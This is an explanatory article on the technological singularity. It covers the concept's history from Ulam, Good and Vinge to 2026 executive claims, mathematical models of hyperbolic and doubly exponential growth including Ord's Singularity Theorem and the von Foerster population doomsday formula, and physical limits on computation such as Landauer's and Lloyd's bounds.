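# Possible trajectories and physical limits of a technological singularity

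## What a technological singularity is supposed to be

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change so fast and deep that human affairs could not continue as before. Most writers on the subject expect machine intelligence to drive it. In the best-known version, AI systems design better AI systems, and each improvement makes the next one faster or larger. This feedback process, called an intelligence explosion, would end in superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every intellectual activity.

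The idea raises three questions. Would such change have to go beyond the physical world, or could it happen within it, and if so, how far could it go under the laws of physics? Would it come suddenly, continue gradually for a long time, or level off? Which outcomes would be good or bad for humans? People have offered confident answers for decades, often while meaning different things by "singularity".

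### From an obituary to a forecast

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann, who had done early work on the theory of computing. They discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which made it look as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in a single sentence that didn't mention thinking machines. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term from complex analysis for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, rather than simply growing to infinity. It is unclear whether Ulam meant the phrase that strictly, but it fits a loss of predictability at least as well as it fits runaway growth.

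The machines came in with the statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (a paper that many writers date to 1965). Good opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. His argument for an explosion takes only a few lines. As premises and conclusions it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
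2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine could design one better than itself. (Good leaves this step unstated.)
5. Its successor could do the same, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

Good's premises don't quite guarantee an intelligence explosion, though he thought it followed "unquestionably". Under those premises, each machine could improve on its designer by only half as much as the machine before it did, gaining one unit, then a half, then a quarter. The machines would keep getting better forever, but the total gain would never reach two units. The premises also don't specify how fast an explosion would be, and it would be slow if the generation time (the time from one AI system to its successor) were thirty years.

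Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the event its name. He first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to a later interview in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. The entry also reproduces his 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, in which he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He also complained that an author who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

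Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that technology would produce superhuman intelligence by one of four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between humans and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also doubted that speed alone would produce such a mind. He suggested that a dog's mind, run very fast, might live through a thousand years of a dog's life without reaching one human insight.

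Vinge based his dates largely on the trend in computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop he describes, a minority put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000, of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, which could make the gap as wide as ten orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every two years, a gap of three orders takes about 20 years to close and a gap of ten takes about 66. Most participants expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. Researchers now measure AI computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, in the format computers use for fractions. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ of these per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in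 a day.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the idea to a much larger audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Kurzweil is explicit that growth rates stay finite throughout, however much the change may look like a rupture to people living before it. (He also writes of humans transcending biology, which is a claim about what people would become and not about speed.)

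### Three claims under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, annoyed by the confusion over the word "singularity", sorted its users into schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school has a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves that forecasters can use to predict when technologies will arrive. Neither version requires a superhuman mind. For example, human engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades.

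Vinge's version of the singularity is a horizon beyond which we can't predict the future. Minds smarter than ours would make that future different in kind. The strong version of the claim is that it would be absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict what such a mind would do would have to be as smart as it is. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. To predict its moves, you would have to play as well as it does. One smarter-than-human machine would be enough to create the horizon, even if it never improved itself. But the strong claim goes too far. A poor player who can't guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still be confident that it will win and certain that it won't move a rook diagonally. The laws of physics would constrain a superintelligence much as the rules of chess constrain Deep Blue.

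Good's argument is the root of the intelligence-explosion school, to which Yudkowsky belongs. Yudkowsky's strong version compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to about ten in all before the process stops, whereas at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred. An explosion doesn't require a smooth trend beforehand and could follow decades of stagnation.

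Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. A forecaster in 2007 might extend Moore's law, the two-year doubling of transistor counts, to 2099, which gives 46 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 7 × 10¹³. If superhuman AI arrives before then, a believer in the horizon has to reject this figure because it is a guess about what smarter minds will do. A believer in the explosion has to reject it as far too slow, since machines would by then be doing the research at machine speed. The two believers would also disagree with each other, because the second predicts a rapid climb until physical limits are reached, which is a prediction about what happens past the horizon.

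### Whether the concept survives criticism

Some of the confusion comes from borrowing the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics. A mathematical singularity is a point at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite or undefined, as 1/x does at x = 0. A gravitational singularity is the region at the centre of a black hole where general relativity gives infinite density and space-time curvature, which many physicists take as a sign that the theory fails there. A technological singularity is a period of history, and nothing in it has to be infinite. Vinge's black-hole image also conflates the singularity with the event horizon, the surface from within which no light escapes. The horizon hides the centre from outside view, but nothing has to become infinite at the horizon, and a traveller could cross that of a very large black hole without noticing.

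One philosophical objection to this confused concept is a trilemma. If "singularity" is meant literally, it names a mathematical artefact that appears in equations and probably never in nature. If it is a metaphor for dramatic technological change, the forecast is based on trend curves, and the data underdetermine it because the same points fit both an exponential and an S-curve that levels off. If it has neither sense, the claim that a singularity is coming soon is meaningless, and so is the advice to prepare for one. On this view, researchers should drop the concept.

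The objection to a literal singularity loses most of its force when the definition doesn't involve infinity. "A period of change too fast and deep for human affairs to continue as before" describes finite events, and Ulam wrote only of the appearance of a singularity. The objection does apply to anyone who treats the infinity in a growth model as a forecast.

The point about S-curves is much better, but it concerns the evidence for a singularity, not the meaning of the word. A standard S-curve falls short of a pure exponential by the fraction of its ceiling that it has already reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling the two differ by 1 percent, and real data on technology are rarely clean enough to show that. So past acceleration can't establish that acceleration will last. A levelling-off can't by itself rule out a singularity either, because what matters is how high the ceiling is. If it were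 a thousand times human ability, progress would follow an S-curve and human affairs would still not continue as before.

The idea of a singularity is not meaningless, since the forecasts have been definite enough to fail. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century, and none did. Vinge described what failure would look like, with hardware progress levelling off and some very powerful computers, but nothing that ever "wakes up". The idea is still vague, though. Without a threshold for how fast change must be, people can announce a singularity more or less at will. A handloom weaver in the 1830s, for example, might reasonably have said that human affairs were not continuing as before.

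### The announcements of 2026

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports this as a claim that AI had become able to improve itself, but it doesn't quote him saying so. In The Indian Express' account of the same interview, *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman describes progress along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, which would support only a claim of accelerating change. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) adds that he had not confirmed the existence of a system capable of endlessly improving itself, and that several researchers regard current models as still dependent on goals, computing infrastructure and training methods that humans supply.

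Altman had used bolder language in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The terms "event horizon" and "takeoff" come from the other two schools. The Indian Express notes that in the same essay he predicted AI systems with novel scientific insights by 2026 and robots doing everyday physical tasks by 2027. Someone past a real horizon of prediction could not justify giving such dates.

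Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, made a similar declaration in January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, which does not quote him or give his reasons. A bare announcement is compatible with all three claims, but it is not evidence for any of them. Other executives were more reserved. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only in the foothills of the singularity, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed the talk as speculation. All of these men lead companies that make money from AI, so their declarations deserve less weight than any evidence they offer.

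Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said of the singularity at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October 2026 that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). In his introduction to the text of the lecture, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark (2026) writes more cautiously of "the early stages of the singularity". His reason is that AI has begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. He also describes a loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and the better infrastructure makes more capable AI possible.

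This comes closer to an intelligence explosion than anything Altman said, but it still falls short of one. The loop depends on human researchers, laboratories and construction sites, which all take time, and Clark expects science in general to speed up only in the coming years. A real loop can also die out if each improvement leads to fewer than one more of similar size. In the extreme case in his lecture, which Anthropic's economists modelled and Asianet Newsable calls "singularity-esque", the American economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is a little more than 9 percent a year over four years, which is very fast for a rich country but far from infinite. The figure is precise enough to check in 2030.

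## When growth models predict infinity

Several mathematical models of technology reach infinity on a specific date, though almost nobody who builds them expects that to happen. The infinity comes from an assumption about how strongly progress speeds up further progress, and small changes to that assumption remove it.

### One equation and its exponent

Many of the models come down to one equation:

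dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of technology or machine capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that scales that rate. The exponent r measures how strongly the rate depends on the current level. If A doubles, the rate stays the same at r = 0, doubles at r = 1 and quadruples at r = 2.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^r and integrate. If A starts at 1 and r is not 1, the result is

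A^(1 − r) = 1 + (1 − r)kt

When r is below 1, the right-hand side keeps rising, so A grows as a power of time and never becomes infinite. When r is above 1, the right-hand side falls and reaches zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k). The left-hand side in this case is 1 divided by a positive power of A, so A must become infinite at that time. This is hyperbolic growth, and the time at which A becomes infinite is a mathematical singularity. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with A = e^(kt), and each doubling takes the same amount of time.

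With k = 0.1 a year, A takes these values:

| r | Formula for A | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.1t | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.56 | 2.25 | 12.3 | 36 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 1.65 | 2.72 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − 0.01t)^10 | 1.67 | 2.87 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | 10/(10 − t) | 2 | infinite | – | – |

The rows for 1 and 1.1 differ by only about 5 percent at year 10, so someone measuring progress that year would struggle to tell which row applied.

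When r = 2, A = 10/(10 − t), and the time left before A reaches infinity is 10/A years. Doubling A takes half that time, or 5/A years. The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third fifteen months. When A is about 260, a doubling takes a week, and the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in the two weeks left.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than a week, perhaps because somebody has to manufacture a chip or train a model. Growth then follows the hyperbola until A is about 260, and after that it is exponential, with one doubling a week. On the day when the hyperbolic formula gives infinity, A is only about 1,000, but another year of weekly doublings would multiply it by 4.5 × 10¹⁵. A minimum doubling time therefore removes the infinity but still leaves extremely fast growth, which only some other limit could slow.

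### Where an exponent above 1 comes from

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population and technology, r = 2 follows from two ordinary-looking assumptions. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2009) sets out the equations. Output is proportional to (AL)^(1 − α), where A is technology, L is population and α lies between 0 and 1. Output per person stays at subsistence, so any extra output supports a larger population. Technology improves at the rate dA/dt = BLA, because more people have more ideas and each idea builds on existing technology.

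If α is one half, the subsistence assumption makes population proportional to technology. Replacing L with A in the last equation then gives a rate of progress proportional to A². For other values of α, population follows dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α]L², which is again the r = 2 case. Technology would grow exponentially if population stayed constant, but the feedback through population raises the exponent from 1 to 2.

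AI researchers built similar loops with machines in place of people. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as humans, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The first equation, dc/dt = Rx, makes the community grow with spending R and with the power each dollar buys. The second makes the growth rate of x proportional to c, at 0.1733c a year, which reproduces the four-year doubling of his day when c is 1. Together they give

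dc/dt = 0.1733(c² − 1)/2 + R

Solomonoff's growth equation contains a c² term, so c becomes infinite in finite time for any positive R. R = 1 means spending enough each year, at starting prices, to buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community. He calculated that c would become infinite after 4.62 years at that rate, 11.11 years at a tenth of it and 21.51 years at a hundredth. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the falling price of computing.

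The roboticist Hans Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) models the growth of world knowledge W and computer speed V. Moravec first assumed that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If humans add knowledge at a steady pace, the result is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers add it at a pace proportional to their own speed, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec considered the assumption too optimistic, since much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, and he weakened it step by step. To his surprise, the model still reached infinity when V was as low as W², which follows if the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. At V = W, growth was merely exponential.

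Ihor Kendiukhov's more recent *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) includes the point at which machines take over the research. Human engineers improve AI exponentially until it matches their intelligence. After that, AI improves itself, and its intelligence A grows according to dA/dt = kA². In an example Kendiukhov offers only as an illustration, human intelligence starts out 100 times ahead and AI doubles every 18 months. AI then takes about ten years to catch up and a little over two more to become infinite. He also points out that data from the exponential phase can't determine how growth will depend on the engineer's intelligence once the engineer is a machine. The forecast therefore depends on assuming the A² term for a period nobody has observed.

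### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Current models of AI research often start from a more pessimistic equation by the economist Charles Jones, in which dA/dt is proportional to L^λ × A^(1 − β), where L is research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, to allow for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β is positive, to allow for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the equation can't produce even exponential growth.

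The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how AI changes the result. If AI does all the research, labour is C × A, where C is computing power and A is the efficiency of the AI software running on it. This product is often called effective compute. Substituting it for L, with computing power held constant, gives r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic whenever λ exceeds β. The strength of this feedback loop still has to be measured. Ord adds that the model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and leaves out any rise in intelligence itself.

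His main complaint is about the power law, which economists use largely for convenience. Ord replaces kA^r with any function f(A) that stays positive. A small climb dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up all the climbs from the starting level A₀ gives the date of the infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, there is a mathematical singularity at t*. For f(A) = 0.1A² and a starting value of 1, the integral is 10 years, as before. For f(A) = A log A, it doesn't converge, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit. A therefore doesn't reach infinity in any finite time.

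Growth of this kind is doubly exponential. If A starts at 2 and dA/dt = 0.1 × A log A, then A is 2 raised to the power e^(0.1t). It reaches about 168 after 20 years, 1.1 million after 30 and 2.7 × 10¹⁶ after 40. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but A is finite on every date. If the logarithm is squared, A reaches infinity in finite time, as Moravec (2003) had noticed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*.

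Ord suggests that A log A could arise if each of A artificial researchers became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their population, because they learn a little from one another. He later found that Kurzweil had proposed the same form for the same reason, and had preferred it because it avoids the infinity. Still, the range between exponential and infinite growth is narrow in these equations, and a little extra difficulty in finding ideas would push growth out of it.

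The zone becomes much wider when Ord models progress in discrete generations instead of continuously, since an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can contribute. If every generation takes six months, there are only 20 in a decade, and 20 finite gains have a finite total however large they are. With a fixed generation time, even a gain of A² per generation, which gives hyperbolic growth in the continuous model, produces only doubly exponential growth.

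So an infinity requires ever shorter generations. Write Tₙ for the time the nth generation takes and ΔAₙ for the gain it brings. Ord's Singularity Theorem states that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

1. the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum (the Zeno condition), and
2. the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … have an infinite sum (the boundlessness condition).

The proof has three cases. If the times have an infinite sum, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite sum, A always stays below a fixed level. If the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, all the generations finish by a finite date, and A grows without bound as that date approaches.

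Ord illustrates the first condition with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. AIs working as researchers double computing speed, which doubles their own speed and halves the time the next doubling takes. The doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, for a total of four years. The total can be finite even if speed grows more slowly than exponentially. If the nth generation of Moravec's machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total has no limit.

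The theorem can give strange results. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then roughly 10⁶²⁰, all in about two years and one month. Yet there is no singularity, because the sum of 1/n is infinite. In a second example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. This produces a singularity after about 101 years, although A gains only about 14 in the first million generations. Those generations take 13.5 years. If the exponent were exactly 1, they would take 14.4 years and there would be no singularity, but no measurement of real AI progress could reliably distinguish the two patterns.

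For people living through an explosion, its speed while growth is still early and finite therefore matters much more than whether it is strictly singular. Ord similarly points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some improvement loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Improving the main training run of a new model takes months. Rewriting the software tools around an existing model can take seconds, but that loop changes only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements soon. Ord guesses that growth would be exponential at human speed, then faster than exponential while automation shortens the generations. Once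 they can't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again at machine speed, and finally level off.

An accelerating trend wouldn't show where AI is on this path. Suppose some capability measure, A, grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. In the standard model, a rising growth rate always means hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a finite time. But if this pattern continued, A would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stay finite on every date.

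An infinity can also come from the choice of measure. For example, an ordinary improvement in an AI system's accuracy, from 99.9 to 100 percent, makes its average time between mistakes infinite. Ord treats the "time horizon" used by the evaluation organisation METR as roughly this kind of measure. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. It could become infinite on METR's kinds of task while the system still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

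### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

One hyperbola has already had a long test. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in *Science*, under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because the animals compete. Humans communicate and cooperate, so von Foerster's team supposed that a larger human population might grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

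N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. As a growth equation this has r = 2.01, almost exactly the value in Kremer's model. The typical error was about 7 percent over nearly two thousand years, and von Foerster's team reckoned that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the evidence of his time.

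The formula gives more than 470 billion people for 1 July 2026. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reproduces the United Nations projection for that day, which is 8.30 billion people, with the population growing at 0.83 percent a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the July figure at 8.2 billion.

Accounts of when the fit failed range from about 1970 to about 2000, mainly because they are based on different quantities. The growth rate was the first to depart from the formula. It peaked at 2.28 percent a year in 1963, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2025). Under the formula, the rate keeps rising and passes 2 percent in 1977, but the actual rate had fallen below 2 percent by then.

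The predicted total held up longer, because population had been running ahead of the formula. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates population's fall behind the formula to around 1993, while *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, shows it still ahead in 1994. That difference is well within the uncertainty of population estimates. For the middle of 2000, the formula gave about 7 billion, but the actual population was about 6.2 billion.

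The cause was a change in how people responded to better conditions. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that population had surged because medicine, hygiene and food production kept more children alive, not because parents wanted more. When fewer children died, parents had fewer children, and contraception and the move to cities contributed to the decline. HuffPost Greece's *Doomsday* also cites education. In terms of Kremer's model, extra output began to raise incomes instead of population.

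Von Foerster's team had called for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to IBTimes UK, the global rate is now slightly below half that level, although nobody built the worldwide mechanism. The United Nations (2024) expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly.

The failure is a reason not to trust a hyperbola just because it has fitted the data for a long time. The predicted date was also less certain than its stated margin of error implied. A blog post on the formula, *End of the world in 2026?*, notes that a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also gives a reasonable fit. But the episode doesn't show that an AI loop, which has different weaknesses, would fail in the same way. The population loop depended on parents' decisions, whereas people can copy software as soon as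 they have computers to run it on. Sandberg concludes that copyable minds would make extremely rapid growth likely.

### A hyperbola that bends

The physicist Christopher Baird (2013) argues in *When will the technological singularity occur?* that a singularity will never happen, because it would require technology to become essentially infinite and every pattern of growth in nature meets a limit. He gives the example of a bridge that the wind shakes at its resonant frequency. The swings grow exponentially, but the bridge breaks long before they could reach the moon.

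Baird's argument starts from technology that doubles every two years, which is exponential growth and would never become infinite. His premise is correct against the hyperbolic models, and the people who build them mostly agree with it. Solomonoff wrote in 1985 that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* observed that "a simple resistive term" removes any singularity, and that such terms always exist.

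The bridge still breaks once its swings are larger than it can bear, even if they never become infinite. Sandberg quotes a similar view from Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat a singularity in a model as an idealisation that points to an abrupt change of regime. He also criticises economists who reject any growth equation that leads to infinite knowledge. A simplified model can be accurate for a limited period without being valid for ever.

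How long a hyperbola stays accurate depends on where the limit is. Adding a ceiling of one million to the earlier example with r = 2 gives dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/1,000,000). The growth rate is 1 percent below that of the pure hyperbola when A reaches 10,000. By then A has grown by four orders of magnitude, and the pure formula would reach infinity about nine hours later. The predicted date can be useful even if growth never becomes infinite. In Solomonoff's equations, with R at 0.1, the research community passes 100 times its original size about six weeks before it becomes infinite. If the equations failed at that moment, the eleven-year forecast would still be nearly right about when the hundredfold growth occurred.

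That is a fair reply to Baird, but it shows only that this is possible. The population hyperbola held from roughly 95 million people to 5.6 billion, a factor of about 60, which is less than two orders of magnitude. In the example with a minimum doubling time of one week, the curve departs from the hyperbola at 260, long before a ceiling of one million could matter.

Exponential growth bends in a similar way, into an S-curve. The usual model is the logistic equation:

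dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling, and the bracketed term has little effect while A is far below it. Growth, in units per year, is fastest when A reaches half of K, then slows towards zero as A approaches K. Sandberg describes a version in which A is knowledge and K is everything that can be known. The singularity would then be the midpoint of the curve, a brief period between a society with almost no technology and one with nearly all possible technology.

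The early part of a logistic curve reveals little about its ceiling, K. Suppose two curves start at 1 with k = 0.1 a year, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of one million. After 30 years the first is at 19.7 and the second at 20.1, a difference of 2 percent. By year 69 the first has reached 500 and the second is close to 1,000. People on the first curve would then be seeing the fastest progress in their history, about 25 units a year, just as it begins to slow, while people on the second would have nearly 70 more years of acceleration ahead. To tell the curves apart in year 30, a forecaster would need evidence from outside them, such as a physical limit on what computers can do.

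## The physical limits of a computer

Physics can supply some of that outside evidence. A computer is a physical object, so the laws that govern heat, energy and light limit how fast it can work and how much it can store, whatever engineers build it from.

### Heat, speed, memory and distance

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must release when it erases information. This Landauer limit is

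Q ≥ kT ln 2

where Q is the heat per erased bit, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is now Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt of power is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second.

The limit exists because the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, so the information about which value it held must go somewhere else, either into another bit or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Ordinary arithmetic also loses information. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), a computer keeps only the answer 4, which could have come from adding 2 and 2 or 1 and 3.

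In *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) estimate that today's computers use about a billion times more energy than the Landauer limit. The ratio depends on whether one counts a single transistor switching or a whole calculation, but it is very large either way.

Speed depends on energy. In the 1990s Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a minimum time to change into a fully distinguishable state:

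t ≥ πħ/2E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for every joule of energy it computes with. Dividing the energy among more circuits doesn't raise the total, because if a million logic gates share the energy equally, each runs at a millionth of the speed.

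Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. In its usual form, mc²/h, it allows a kilogram about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second, a quarter of what the Margolus-Levitin bound allows. Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The later Margolus-Levitin theorem does not rely on that misreading.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits memory. A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂N bits, and Bekenstein argued that a system of radius R and energy E can store no more than

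I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. A kilogram within a radius of five centimetres could hold at most about 10⁴² bits, if all its mass counted as energy.

Finally, no signal travels faster than light, which takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres. An ordinary three-gigahertz processor completes one cycle in that time. The faster a computer's parts work, the more operations each part performs before a signal from another can reach it, so a very fast computer of any significant size has to do most of its work in parallel.

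### A laptop made of radiation

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc². If all of that energy drives computation, the Margolus-Levitin bound allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Lloyd then estimated the laptop's memory from the largest number of states a litre with that much energy could have. He found that radiation would allow the most states. The laptop would therefore have to convert all its matter into energy, and its contents would look like a plasma at about 590 million kelvin, or as Lloyd puts it, "a little piece of the Big Bang". It could hold 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Bekenstein's limit of 10⁴² bits is far higher because it applies to any system of that size and energy. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second, or roughly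 ten billion times while light crossed the machine.

Such a laptop could correct an error only by radiating the wrong bit away through its surface. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun, and energy equal to its entire mass-energy would pass through it in less than a nanosecond. He concludes that a real machine would have to run much more slowly.

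If the same kilogram collapses into a black hole, it has a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, several hundred billion times smaller than a proton's. Its energy is unchanged, so the maximum is still 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but its memory shrinks to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 4,800 terabytes. A signal can travel around the hole in about the time a bit takes to flip, so the machine can work through a long chain of steps instead of many separate tasks at once.

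The black hole would also evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after performing around 10³² operations, and would release as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb. Its user would have to read the answer from the Hawking radiation, which quantum theory predicts that black holes emit. Lloyd's calculation assumes that the information that went into the black hole comes out in this radiation, and he says a full account must wait for a theory of quantum gravity.

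Ng, in *Clocks, Computers, Black Holes, Spacetime Foam, and Holographic Principle*, disputes the black hole's speed and puts it at 10³⁵ per second instead of 10⁵¹. Much of the gap seems to arise because Ng counts the machine's steps per second, while Lloyd counts bit flips per second across all 10¹⁶ bits. Lloyd's total works out at about 10³⁴ flips per second for each bit.

*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (Gambini, Porto and Pullin, 2005) derives a tighter bound. Ordinary quantum mechanics assumes a perfect clock. But a more accurate clock has to be heavier, and a clock with too much mass in too small a space would become a black hole. By this argument, even the best possible clock has an uncertainty of about 10⁻²⁹ seconds when it measures one second. That uncertainty slightly blurs every quantum state and causes errors, which increase quickly as more energy goes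 into each operation. Since the computer can't remove errors faster than light can carry them away, Gambini and colleagues find that it can't use all its energy. Their limit for a one-kilogram computer is 10⁴⁷ operations a second if it runs them in parallel and 10⁴² if it runs them one after another.

Even the lower of these figures is enormously beyond current hardware. An AI chip performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and one FLOP takes very roughly a thousand elementary logical operations. Counting the chip with its packaging as a kilogram gives this comparison:

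| One kilogram of computer | Operations per second | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI chip | about 10¹⁸ | 1,000 logical operations per FLOP |
| Ordinary matter, Lloyd | 10⁴⁰ | One bit on each atomic nucleus, flipping 10¹⁵ times a second |
| Single chain of steps, Gambini and colleagues | 10⁴² | Mass-energy available for computing, imperfect clocks |
| Working in parallel, Gambini and colleagues | 10⁴⁷ | The same |
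| Ultimate laptop, Lloyd | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | All mass-energy at work, perfect clocks |

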